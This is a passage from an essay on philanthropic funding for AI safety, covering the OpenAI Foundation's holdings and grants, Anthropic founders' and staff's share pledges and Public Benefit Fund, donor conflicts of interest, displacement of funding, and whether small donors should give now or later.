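Prizes avoid some of the guesswork because judges can look at finished work. Lightcone's Corrigibility Research Fund, which supports research on AI systems that let people correct them, has paid $75,000 in prizes for existing work. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has offered between $5 million and $20 million for starting security inspections between leading AI laboratories. But prizes are paid after the work is done, so they suit laboratories with large budgets better than researchers who need income while they work.

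## Donations from the wealth of AI companies

OpenAI's nonprofit parent and the people who own shares in Anthropic could give far more to AI safety than any fund described so far. Together with Anthropic itself, they have promised more than $200 billion to charitable or public purposes, nearly all of it in shares of the two companies. By late 2026 they still held most of it and had promised very little to AI safety.

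### OpenAI's start as a charity

OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory meant to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Its founders announced that backers had committed $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations. Elon Musk, one of the founders, donated $38 million, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit, sides with OpenAI in bitter feud* (2026).

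OpenAI's nonprofit spent $51 million in 2018, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). At that rate, the $130 million it received from donors would have lasted about two and a half years, and large AI models were going to need far more computing. SFist's *Federal Jury and Judge Side With OpenAI, Dismissing Elon Musk's Case* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyers later presented evidence that Musk had agreed in 2018 that OpenAI would probably need a for-profit arm with major investors. He was probably right about the cost. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion by June 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz's commentary on its prospectus. That is about a thousand times what donors gave OpenAI.

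In 2019 OpenAI placed a "capped-profit" company beneath the nonprofit, which could take money from investors but limited what they could earn. The nonprofit's own spending fell to $3.3 million that year. In 2024 it received $4,433 in contributions. Although it controlled one of the world's most valuable start-ups, it ended that year with assets of about $14 million, according to Bloomberg figures carried by Investor.bg.

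OpenAI restructured again in October 2025, when the company became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider wider interests as well as investors' returns. The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and kept control of the company. It also received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, and a right to more if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. By the end of 2025 the shares were worth $140.2 billion and the rights to further shares were worth $26.8 billion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026).

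The early donations did very well as an investment for charity, since the Foundation's 26% stake in the company was worth about a thousand times what donors had given. But those donors had funded a laboratory without investors, and investors and staff now own most of the company.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, "stole a charity". He asked for both men to be removed and for more than $100 billion in damages to be paid to OpenAI's nonprofit.

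The trial began in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026. On 18 May a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. He had three years to sue for breach of a charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. Musk had argued that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2023. OpenAI replied that he had been close enough to its early workings to know sooner.

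The court therefore never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity's purpose. Musk said he would appeal and warned that the result would damage charitable giving in America. OpenAI's lead lawyer called the suit a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor of Musk's own AI company, xAI. That rivalry is a good reason to doubt Musk's motives, but it doesn't settle whether the charity kept its word to donors.

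State regulators had more influence over OpenAI's restructuring than any donor. They negotiated with OpenAI for months beforehand, and the final agreement left the nonprofit's board in charge. Musk sued five years after OpenAI created its for-profit company in 2019. A donor who objects to a charity's new direction would do well to complain to a regulator early.

### What the OpenAI Foundation has given

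The nonprofit gave $2.6 million in 2023 and about $7.6 million in 2024. The 2024 grants included $1 million for an AI safety fund at the Meridian Institute and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for research on controlling AI more capable than people, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Together they made up about a quarter of that year's giving.

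The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million in 2025, almost all of it to community groups. OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* records $40.5 million for 208 of these groups in December 2025 and a further $9.5 million later. The Foundation gave another $50 million to 163 nonprofits in the fund's second round, in October 2026. OpenAI Foundation's *Supporting Communities* (2026) lists the fund's priorities as community services, arts organisations and local journalism.

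When OpenAI restructured, the OpenAI Foundation said it would spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience", but gave no timetable. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (March 2026), the Foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, promised at least $1 billion over the following year. AI resilience covers the safety of children who use AI, protection against biological threats, and the safety of AI models. To make models safer, the Foundation plans to pay for independent testing, industry standards and basic research.

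By late September the Foundation had announced commitments of $815 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to figures collected by Manifund. Approved grant agreements count towards its $1 billion goal, so it could reach the goal with most of the money still unpaid.

The Foundation said in June that it was completing more than $130 million in AI resilience grants. By 1 November it had not published a list of them. If it divided $130 million equally among the three areas, model safety would receive about $43 million, about an eighth of what Coefficient Giving committed in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field. Manifund's much higher figure of $250 million for 2026 is only a forecast. The Foundation has named three people on its AI resilience team and offers AI safety groups no way to apply for grants.

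A billion dollars is only 0.6% of the Foundation's holdings at the end of 2025. American private foundations must generally pay out about 5% of their investment assets each year, which would be more than $8 billion on holdings of that size. The rule doesn't cover public charities, but it is a rough guide to how much a foundation this rich could spend.

### The promises of Anthropic's founders and staff

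Anthropic was a public benefit corporation from the start, so it has no parent charity. The charitable money it generates comes from pledges by its owners and the company itself.

All seven Anthropic co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In January, Fortune (2026) reported a Forbes estimate that each had about $3.7 billion, which made the pledges worth about $21 billion in total. When Anthropic listed its shares in November at $83 each, the same 80% was worth $112 billion, according to an Associated Press report on KSL. If the price fell back to the $25.91 that investors paid in February, the pledges would be worth about $35 billion.

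About half of Anthropic's staff take part in a scheme to match their gifts of shares, according to The New Indian Express' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund*. It works as follows:

1. An employee pledges shares to charity.
2. Once the employee fully owns the shares and is free to transfer them, they go to a charity or a donor-advised fund.
3. Anthropic adds Class N shares, which carry no vote. Longer-serving staff get three for each share they give. Staff whose job offers came on or after 17 May 2024 get one.
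4. The charity or fund can sell the shares and spend the proceeds.

A long-serving employee who gives 1,000 shares, worth $83,000 at the listing price, therefore sends charity $332,000 once Anthropic adds its match. A newer colleague's gift of the same size produces $166,000. Many of the backers in the Singularity Institute's matching drives would probably have given anyway. Anthropic has less obvious reason to give the matching shares away without the scheme, so its match is more likely to be new money for charity. Anthropic's other shareholders bear the cost, because each then owns a smaller part of the company.

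Anthropic staff have already donated some shares. The company recorded a $2 billion expense to match those donated in August 2026, and in October it handed over about 28 million Class N shares, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. At a match of between one and three shares for each share donated, staff must have given between 9 million and 28 million shares, worth roughly $0.7 billion to $2 billion.

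Far more money is still to come. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports an estimate by the news site TechCrunch that Anthropic staff have pledged about $23 billion and that the company's matching donations could add $53 billion. Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares for the match. The actual sum depends on the share price and on whether staff keep their pledges. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

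Even then, working charities may have to wait, because the law sets no deadline for paying money out of donor-advised funds. Anthropic has arrangements with providers of these funds, such as Daffy. Daffy's chief executive expects young AI workers to give quickly. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, also sees reasons for AI donors to hurry, but told the Associated Press that few technology executives had managed to "empty the safe".

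### The Public Benefit Fund

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. That is about 850 million shares, worth about $80 billion at $95 each. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises by half, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*. With the listing price as the baseline, the board could first do this at $124.50 a share.

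The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic owns outright. Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund* explains that Anthropic chose this over a 501(c)(3) charity for more flexibility, for example to make direct payments to groups of people affected by AI. Anthropic had ruled out using the shares for lobbying or political giving, but had not yet published the fund's governance, criteria or timetable. Shares held in the fund are less certain to go to charity than shares in a donor-advised fund, because Anthropic still owns the company that holds them.

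The fund's first commitment is $200 million to study AI's effects on workers. Anthropic also gave $50 million to the city of San Francisco, but that money did not come from the fund.

| Source | Promised | Transferred | Granted | For AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $25 billion | Already holds $167 billion in shares and rights | Nearly $200 million paid by September 2026 | Part of $130 million or more |
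| Anthropic's co-founders | $112 billion | No total published | No total published | No sum announced |
| Anthropic's staff and the company's match | About $76 billion | About $2.7 billion to $4 billion | No total published | No sum announced |
| Public Benefit Fund | About $80 billion | Anthropic owns the fund | $200 million committed | No sum announced |

The rows use different share prices and some may overlap, so they don't add up to a reliable total.

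### How much might reach AI safety

If 5% of the total from staff gifts and the match went to AI safety, the field would receive $3.8 billion, about twice what Manifund expects all AI safety funders to give in 2026.

There are good reasons to expect at least some of this wealth to go to AI safety organisations. TechCrunch's interviews suggested that Anthropic employees would give much of their money to AI safety research and to organisations connected with effective altruism. According to Transformer, nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco early in 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence laboratory combined.

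But effective altruists also care about poverty and animals, and charities in those areas are preparing for the same donors. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has found investment to supply many more of them with the phones they need to receive it. The philosopher Peter Singer called the new wealth a "once-in-a-lifetime" chance to act against extreme poverty. At least one of Anthropic's founders plans to give to a savings scheme for American children, according to the US treasury secretary. AI safety groups that hire staff expecting a fixed share of the donations could receive much less than they planned for.

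AI companies also give directly to safety research, though on a much smaller scale. In October 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia promised British researchers computing valued at $250 million over five years, which they can't use to pay salaries. Mercor, which sells AI training data, set up a $5 million fund that excludes start-ups selling such data. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, started an AI Safety Fund of a little over $10 million in 2023 and seems to be winding it down.

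### When donors own part of the company under review

Some AI safety nonprofits test Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and others want governments to stop the companies from building more powerful ones. A donor who owns shares in either company could lose money if such a group succeeds.

Giving the shares away doesn't remove this conflict. If Anthropic's share price fell by 10%, its founders' pledge would lose about $11 billion in value. A founder who planned to give away all the pledged shares would still have a charitable reason to want a high price, because a fall would leave less for the causes they support. Similarly, a charity expecting a gift of 10,000 shares at $83 each would lose $83,000 if it published an evaluation that cut the price by 10%.

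The OpenAI Foundation has the same problem on a larger scale. A 1% fall in the value of its OpenAI holdings would cost it about $1.7 billion, more than it has promised to spend in a year. It intends to fund independent tests of AI models, in work led by Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The Foundation describes itself as a separate corporation that operates independently. It also controls OpenAI, so its board could put safety ahead of the share price, but doing so would make the Foundation poorer.

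Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei, one of its founders. He led the writing of a new version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in February 2026, which sets out how it will manage the risks of its models. The policy recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires that Anthropic's reviewers have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky then raised the issue of donations on LessWrong, noting that many Anthropic employees belong to the AI safety community socially and "could be a major source of donations" for nonprofits that might do the reviewing.

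A nonprofit that received half its budget from Anthropic's staff might be reluctant to publish a damaging review of the company, even if it owned no Anthropic shares. A rule that considers only the financial interests a reviewer owns, such as shares, would miss this.

Critics fear that Anthropic staff will avoid funding the company's opponents. Transformer quoted an effective altruist who predicted that donors in the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them". It also said it was reasonable to suspect that PauseAI, MIRI and Evitable would get little of the money. This could happen even if donors aren't cynical, because people who chose to work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company should build advanced AI, and are unlikely to consider a campaign to stop it the best use of their money.

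The ways staff can give also disadvantage campaigners. Donor-advised funds generally pay charities, and the Public Benefit Fund won't use its shares for lobbying or political giving. A charity that trains researchers can easily receive this money, but a group lobbying for a ban on superintelligence would mostly have to ask staff for cash donations that are neither matched nor tax-deductible.

Supporters of accepting the money can reply that the staff give as individuals and that Anthropic doesn't choose the recipients. Many of the staff also know the technical subject well and can recognise good research. Their gifts should be safer from being reclaimed than FTX's were. The charity worker and blogger Jeff Kaufman told Transformer that nobody would reclaim donations of shares that staff had earned legitimately, even if AI companies collapsed.

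Refusing donations from everyone with a stake in AI would also cost safety organisations a great deal of money, because the field's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. His gift to MIRI shows that someone who invested in an AI company can fund its critics, although he had already moved his Anthropic shares into a nonprofit.

There is not yet enough evidence to tell whether Anthropic's staff will do the same. Outsiders may never find out, because providers of donor-advised funds don't have to reveal which donor recommended a grant. This privacy could encourage employees to support critics of Anthropic without telling colleagues, but it would also keep outsiders from noticing if employees avoided funding critics altogether.

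### Rules for refusing money or giving it away

METR has one of the stricter rules. It refuses gifts from employees of the leading AI companies, so it could not accept the donations Karnofsky described. This protects its judgement but has a considerable drawback, since some of the people best able to understand its work can't donate to it.

The Astralis Foundation, a grantmaker, has a similar rule, which also covers money from governments and from political parties active in AI policy. Transformer had expected Astralis to benefit from Anthropic's new wealth, but the rule bars it from taking money from donors who still work at Anthropic. Groups that want to avoid Anthropic's influence therefore have a possible funder that doesn't depend on the company's staff, though Astralis doesn't take unsolicited requests.

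Both rules concern where donors work, but an outside investor with $50 million in Anthropic shares has a much larger stake in the company than a new employee with $500,000. A nonprofit worried about financial motives would need to ask what its large donors own as well as who employs them.

Coefficient Giving has a policy of donating shares in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation. It expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The charity doesn't work on AI policy, so it can hold the shares without the same conflict of interest. The policy doesn't address personal ties between Coefficient's staff and people at AI companies.

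Anthropic has partly separated its charitable gifts from control of the company. Class N shares carry no vote while a charity or the Public Benefit Fund holds them. However, Mowshowitz points out that staff also receive Class E shares, almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Class E shares carry votes on certain special matters, so employees who pledge more have more say in those decisions.

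How strict a nonprofit's rules on donations from AI companies and their staff should be depends on its work. People have little reason to trust an evaluator's findings if they suspect that the company's staff could punish it for them, so a ban like METR's makes sense. A course for new researchers has less reason to refuse donations, especially if it could survive the loss of any one donor. Groups between these extremes could take grants from a fund that has already sold the shares AI company staff donated. If the fund's managers chose the grants, the donors would have no say over which groups received the money, and the groups would not lose any of it if Anthropic's share price fell.

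## What an extra donation adds, and when to give it

A donor with $1,000 may doubt that AI safety groups need it, because one funder expects to commit more than $1 billion this year and Anthropic's staff may soon give more. How much good the $1,000 does depends partly on how larger donors respond to it and how much money arrives later.

### When one donor's money replaces another's

Suppose a charity needs $500,000 for the coming year, and a large funder has decided to pay whatever is still missing at the end of December. If the only other donor gives $10,000 in November, the funder pays $490,000 instead of $500,000. The charity's budget is the same either way, and the funder has $10,000 more for its next choice. Effective altruists call this "funging", from "fungible".

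Let D be the size of the gift, d the share of it that the funder offsets by giving less, and b the value of a dollar at the funder's next choice, compared with a dollar at this charity. The gift is then worth

D(1 − d) + Ddb.

The table applies this to the $10,000 gift.

| What the funder does | Change for the charity | Value if the funder's next choice is 80% as good | Value if the funder would never spend the money |
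|---|---|---|---|
| Pays whatever is missing | None | $8,000 | $0 |
| Pays half of whatever is missing | +$5,000 | $9,000 | $5,000 |
| Gives a fixed amount | +$10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Adds a dollar for each dollar from others | +$20,000 | $12,000 | $20,000 |

The last row can apply even when nobody has advertised a match. According to Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), many of its top grantees want only a minority of their money from one source. A dollar from another donor can therefore allow a grantee to accept about a dollar more from Good Ventures.

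Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, discussed whether small donations displace money from large funders in *Despite billions of extra funding, small donors can still have a significant impact* (2021). Open Philanthropy had recently given $11 million to the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley. Todd argued that another $1,000 from a small donor would either expand the group's budget or let Open Philanthropy give it $1,000 less next time and spend that money elsewhere. Either way, he thought, the donor would do about as much good as Open Philanthropy's last $1,000.

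Carl Shulman, who had advised Open Philanthropy, argued in *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin* (2016) that a donor who trusts a large funder can give to one of its grantees and ask the funder to reduce its own grant. He concluded that the donor should treat the value of the funder's last dollar as a minimum and try to beat it. This is less reassuring for donors who disagree with the funder. If someone who wants a halt to AI development gives to a campaign and the funder cuts its own grant to that campaign, the freed money may go to research at a group the donor thinks is making matters worse.

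The argument also depends on the funder spending the freed money. In 2016 Good Ventures had about $10 billion and expected to support only around $150 million of grants. Todd estimated in 2021 that effective altruist donors were giving away about 1% of their capital a year. If a funder has too few staff to make more grants, another $10,000 in its account may achieve nothing for years. This objection is weaker now that Coefficient expects to give about a tenth of its main donors' wealth in 2026.

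Displacement also gives donors a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver’s dilemma”* (2014) describes two donors, Alice and Bob, who would each cover a charity's whole shortfall if the other didn't, so each hopes the other will pay first. GiveWell's preferred solution was for each to pay half. It also had Good Ventures announce its grants before the busy December giving season, so that individual donors could change what a charity received that year.

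Splitting the cost may only delay the displacement, as *Annual 'splitting' of funding gaps can be partial funging* (2016) points out. Suppose a funder pays half of a charity's shortfall each year and the rest carries over. A $10,000 gift made after the funder has paid reduces next year's shortfall by $10,000, so the funder gives $5,000 less that year and $2,500 less the year after. Over many years, these reductions add up to nearly the whole gift.

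### What the field has been short of

Until about 2014, AI safety groups mostly said they needed money. In an early LessWrong discussion, a supporter of the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's research group at Oxford, said it could hire more researchers if it had more money. A two-year post cost about $200,000. This was better evidence of need than the Singularity Institute could offer in 2011, when its staff had no immediate plans for more money. But the supporter guessed that only one in every two or three people the Oxford group hired met the standard it wanted, so money was not its only problem.

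As Good Ventures and other rich donors arrived, the emphasis moved from money to skilled people. Todd estimated that about $50 billion was committed to effective altruist causes in 2021. He still thought donations did a lot of good, but advised people who had taken well-paid jobs to donate to consider working on the problems directly. He pointed to the gap between what donors had promised and what they were spending. However, promises are a poor guide to how much a particular charity can raise. In comments on *Despite billions of extra funding*, the head of a small organisation complained that talk of abundant money had made fundraising harder, because potential donors assumed someone else had already given. A year later FTX collapsed, and part of the promised money disappeared.

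A shortage of money then became the main complaint again. According to *There should be more AI safety orgs*, the Long-Term Future Fund had so little money that independent researchers struggled to get grants, though a later update to the post suggested the shortage might have eased. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Todd (2025) reported that funding had not kept pace with the field's growth since ChatGPT, which he had seen as an evaluator for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Good Ventures supplied more than half of the philanthropic money and had stopped funding several kinds of work, including that of many Republican-leaning think tanks.

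In October 2025, Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists had spent about 20 times as much on climate change in 2023 as on AI safety in 2024. Under Manifund's forecast for 2026, that ratio would fall to between five and eight. The comparison shows that AI safety received less attention, but it doesn't show what the next dollar would achieve.

By 2026, however, Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, named staff time as the main thing preventing it from doing more, and reported having more promising projects than people to work on them. Luke Muehlhauser, who once ran the Singularity Institute, now leads a grantmaking team at Coefficient. He wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that dozens of philanthropists hoped to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI over several years, but few people could find and check projects for them.

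Muehlhauser was trying to recruit staff, which gave him a reason to stress the shortage. One reader, who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, wasn't convinced and named five groups, including METR and MATS, that he thought could each use another $10 million. If he was right, a funder could give them $50 million without much investigation. Muehlhauser declined to discuss particular groups but gave several reasons why a good one might still need money, each with different implications for a small donor.

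| Why a good group may still need money | What a small gift probably does |
|---|---|
| It wants less of its income from Coefficient | Adds its full value, and may unlock more from Coefficient |
| The extra work is useful but falls below Coefficient's standard | Pays for that work, which Coefficient considers less valuable than its own last grant |
| Its needs grew after Coefficient's last review | Pays for the work until the next review |
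| Coefficient's staff haven't had time to investigate | Brings the work forward by some months, then may displace Coefficient's money |

The reader's and Muehlhauser's claims can both be true, because money and skilled people are most useful together. A laboratory that can't find a research manager gains little from another $200,000, while a trained researcher without a salary has to find other work. Small projects still seem to be short of money. Reviewers in grantmaking.ai's 2026 round endorsed 58 projects that received nothing. Funding them all at the round's average grant of about $30,000 would have cost less than $2 million.

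### Giving now or later

A donor who waits can invest the money, learn more and perhaps find a better charity. Todd listed two reasons for a large foundation to spread out its giving: each dollar achieves less if it spends too much in one year, and the money it keeps invested can grow. He also suggested that small donors could save money as insurance in case the big donors left. Such savings would have been useful when FTX collapsed a year later.

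For AI safety, the strongest reason not to wait is that a dangerous system could arrive before the money is spent. A donor can compare the two options by multiplying together four numbers:

(1 + r)ⁿ × s × m × k

Here r is the yearly return on investment and n is the number of years. s is the chance that a donation can still help after n years, m is the value of an extra dollar to the field then compared with now, and k is how much better the donor's choice will be after learning more. Waiting is better if the result is above 1.

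At a 5% return over five years, $10,000 grows to about $12,760. Suppose a donor sees a 30% chance that giving then will be too late, and expects new donors to halve the value of an extra dollar. Waiting would then do 1.276 × 0.7 × 0.5, or about 0.45, times as much good as giving now, before counting anything the donor learns. Waiting is better only if five years of learning would make the donation at least 2.2 times as effective. A donor who thinks AI is decades away and expects no new donors would gain 28% by waiting, even without learning anything.

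The growth of the field can matter more than investment returns in deciding when to give. Shulman used a model in which each doubling of a field's funding does the same amount of good. In this model, an extra dollar does 90% less good if the field grows tenfold, and 99% less if it grows a hundredfold. Coefficient's commitments to technical safety, security and training rose from $168 million in 2024 to a projected $1 billion or more in 2026. If those commitments were the field's only money, a dollar given in 2024 would do as much good as about six given in 2026. This probably overstates the difference, because better AI models and more trained researchers have created new work worth funding.

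Coefficient Giving also favours early donations because organisations need time to hire and make plans. It thinks they can do more with money today than with the same amount in two years. Early donations benefit training courses and new organisations most, because these can prepare the field to use later donations well.

### Kaufman's argument about Anthropic's money

In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) applied this reasoning to the fortunes that Anthropic's staff were about to receive. He normally gave away half his income but was considering drawing on his savings to give more before the end of the year. He regretted not giving more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

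In his example, other donors will give a charity $1 million this year and $10 million next year, and he has $200,000 to give. If he splits it evenly, the charity gets $1.1 million and then $10.1 million. If he gives everything now, it gets $1.2 million and then $10 million. The second $100,000 would add 9% to this year's budget but only 1% to next year's.

If what a charity achieves each year grows with the logarithm of its budget, giving everything now would do about 73% more good than splitting the donation. Giving everything now would raise the current budget by 20%, adding ln(1.2), or 0.182. Splitting would raise the budget by 10% now and 1% later, adding ln(1.1) + ln(1.01), or 0.105. Kaufman put less weight on these diminishing returns than on the benefit of smoother growth, since programmes take time to expand.

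Readers challenged the forecast more than the arithmetic. Michael Dickens guessed that Anthropic had a 30% chance of listing its shares by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance of never listing them. Nick Laing expected the donations to be disappointing because few people under 40 give away millions after a windfall. Vasco Grilo calculated that tenfold growth in donations across effective altruism would bring them to about $9 billion in 2026. He also doubted that large funders had misjudged future giving so badly that a donated dollar would lose much of its value within a year.

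David Manheim pointed out that when to give depends on the cause. A donor who favours interpretability research, which studies how AI models work internally, should expect a lot of new money and could pay for training now. A donor who supports PauseAI probably shouldn't expect Anthropic's listing to help. Another reader added that the argument for giving soon was strongest for 501(c)(3) charities, because Anthropic staff had pledged much of their stock to such charities. A donor to a lobbying group has less reason to hurry, since less of the new money can reach the group.

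The listing came in November 2026, much sooner than Dickens expected. Manifund expects the field's funders to give more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025, so money given in December 2025 arrived before a large increase. Kaufman was right to expect more money, but partly for the wrong reason, because nearly half of the increase came from Coefficient and it is not clear that Anthropic's staff have contributed much so far.

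His argument still applies in December 2026, because many staff can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring. But the gain from giving early is likely to be smaller. If Anthropic's staff and the company's match send AI safety $3.8 billion over four years, or $950 million a year, the yearly total would rise from the $1.85 billion forecast for 2026 to $2.8 billion. Under the same logarithmic assumption, a dollar given in 2026 would be worth about 1.5 dollars given later, whereas a dollar given in 2025 would be worth 3.3 given in 2026.

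### What small donors can still do better

Large funders avoid some work for political or reputational reasons. Shulman explained that a controversy over one grant can distract a foundation's managers, upset its staff and damage its work on other causes. A donor with no staff and no other projects has much less to lose. Coefficient Giving said that funding conservative groups, for example, might be valuable but not suit Good Ventures.

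The Midas Project, which campaigns to make AI companies keep their safety commitments, told donors in late 2024 that some institutions found its work too adversarial to support, though it expected money from one large funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It had started that summer with about $25,000 and wanted another $119,000 to last until mid-2025. An extra $30,000 would be enough to hire a second full-time employee. It admitted that it did not yet have a strong record of changing what companies did.

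Some of this advantage remains in 2026, since neither Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund nor the Survival and Flourishing Fund will pay for every kind of campaign. But Dustin Moskovitz's $10 million gift to MIRI shows that a controversial group can also attract a very large donor. Todd warned that large grantmakers have already considered and rejected many of the organisations that say they need money. A donor should find out why, because a grantmaker's fear that a project will do harm should worry the donor too, even though its fear of bad publicity needn't.

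The size of a gift also matters in elections, because many political campaigns can't accept more than about $5,000 from one person. Todd also noted that many small gifts are better evidence of public support than a few big ones. Public First Action's $80 million suggests that AI safety politics as a whole no longer depends on small donors, but contribution limits still prevent one rich supporter from paying for a candidate's whole campaign.

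Small donors can also make a charity more independent, if they don't simply follow its main funder. But they are unlikely to balance the largest grants. Coefficient's support for Epoch AI averages about $22.7 million a year. MIRI's 2025 drive had about 350 donors, who gave an average of about $5,150. Epoch would need some 4,400 such donors a year to match Coefficient's support, while a small group with a budget of $200,000 could raise half of it from 20.

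Individual donors once had a clearer advantage in speed. According to Manifund, BlueDot now offers new projects up to $200,000 and decides in about four weeks, in addition to making rapid grants. The Falcon Fund, which makes most of its grants through Manifund in sums of $25,000 to $150,000, aims to decide within a week. A donor can still act faster, for example by paying a friend's rent the next day, but knowing the friend's abilities now matters more than saving a few days. Coefficient's open calls can take three months, so a private gift may still help a larger project that is about to run out of money.

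Small gifts usually come without conditions. In the early LessWrong discussion, a critic complained that only some of the Future of Humanity Institute's recent hires were working on AI risk. A member of the Institute replied that this was partly because it had too little unrestricted money and had to apply for academic grants, which required it to do less relevant work. The member thought it would be unfortunate if donors treated the mix of hires as a reason not to give.

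Restrictions are still common among newer funders. Nvidia is giving British researchers computing power instead of money for salaries. The Foresight Institute's latest funding call required grantees to publish their code openly and limited overheads to 10% of the grant. But Coefficient gave BlueDot $25.6 million over three years for general support, and further unrestricted gifts make little difference to groups with that kind of backing. They help most where a group relies on project grants that don't cover its rent or accounting.

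*A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* puts the cost of supporting ten people for a year at roughly $1 million. At that rate, $1,000 buys between three and four days of one person's work. That is a modest amount, but the $68 million Coefficient has given to someone else doesn't reduce it.

Finding a good use for $1,000 can take more time than the gift justifies. Shulman's solution was a donor lottery, in which 100 people each contribute $1,000 and a random draw decides who directs the $100,000. Each still directs $1,000 on average. If the winner spends 50 hours on research, which is Habryka's estimate for choosing grants well, each entrant spends an average of half an hour. A lottery suits people who care only about the expected result, since 99 of the 100 will direct nothing.

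### The view that the field has enough money

Some critics think that more money would achieve little, because a large funder has probably already paid for any project that is clearly excellent. In their view, a donor should ask what the funder knows about a project it refused, while a gift to a project it agreed to fund may only displace its money. This is a sensible warning about projects that big funders have investigated, but Coefficient has never evaluated most small projects.

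Todd's main answer was that donors should consider how much good the next dollar does rather than total funding, and that this can fall without becoming negligible. In global health, he expected that after a large increase in funding, the least effective grants GiveWell supported would go from about ten times as good as giving cash to poor people to about seven times, a 30% fall. AI safety has no comparable estimate, so nobody can tell whether its decline has been 30% or 90%. Coefficient Giving claimed in 2025 that it could usually offer outside donors opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. But the offer was meant for very large donors, and Coefficient made it before its own giving nearly tripled.

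Others fear that plentiful money would make the work worse. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, published in December 2025 as donors prepared for Anthropic to go public, recalled that effective altruists had the same worry in early 2022. People boasted online that they could get $10,000 by pretending to care about a cause, and a $50,000 scholarship for teenagers seemed likely to encourage cheating. FTX's collapse ended that discussion before anyone settled how serious the problem was.

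The evidence from 2022 is mostly anecdotal, but the incentives are real. A 15-minute form makes it easy for talented students to get help, but also for dishonest applicants to ask for it. More money can also raise costs without adding much work. Coefficient now encourages grantees to pay higher salaries to compete for talent. This may bring in better researchers, but it may also mean paying existing ones more for the same research.

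One reader suggested that grantmakers ask applicants to show some new work on the problem, such as a detailed analysis or a small project finished in their spare time. This would exclude some people who can't afford to work unpaid. But it would suit small donors, because they can read one person's work closely before giving, while a fund with hundreds of applications may have only minutes for each.
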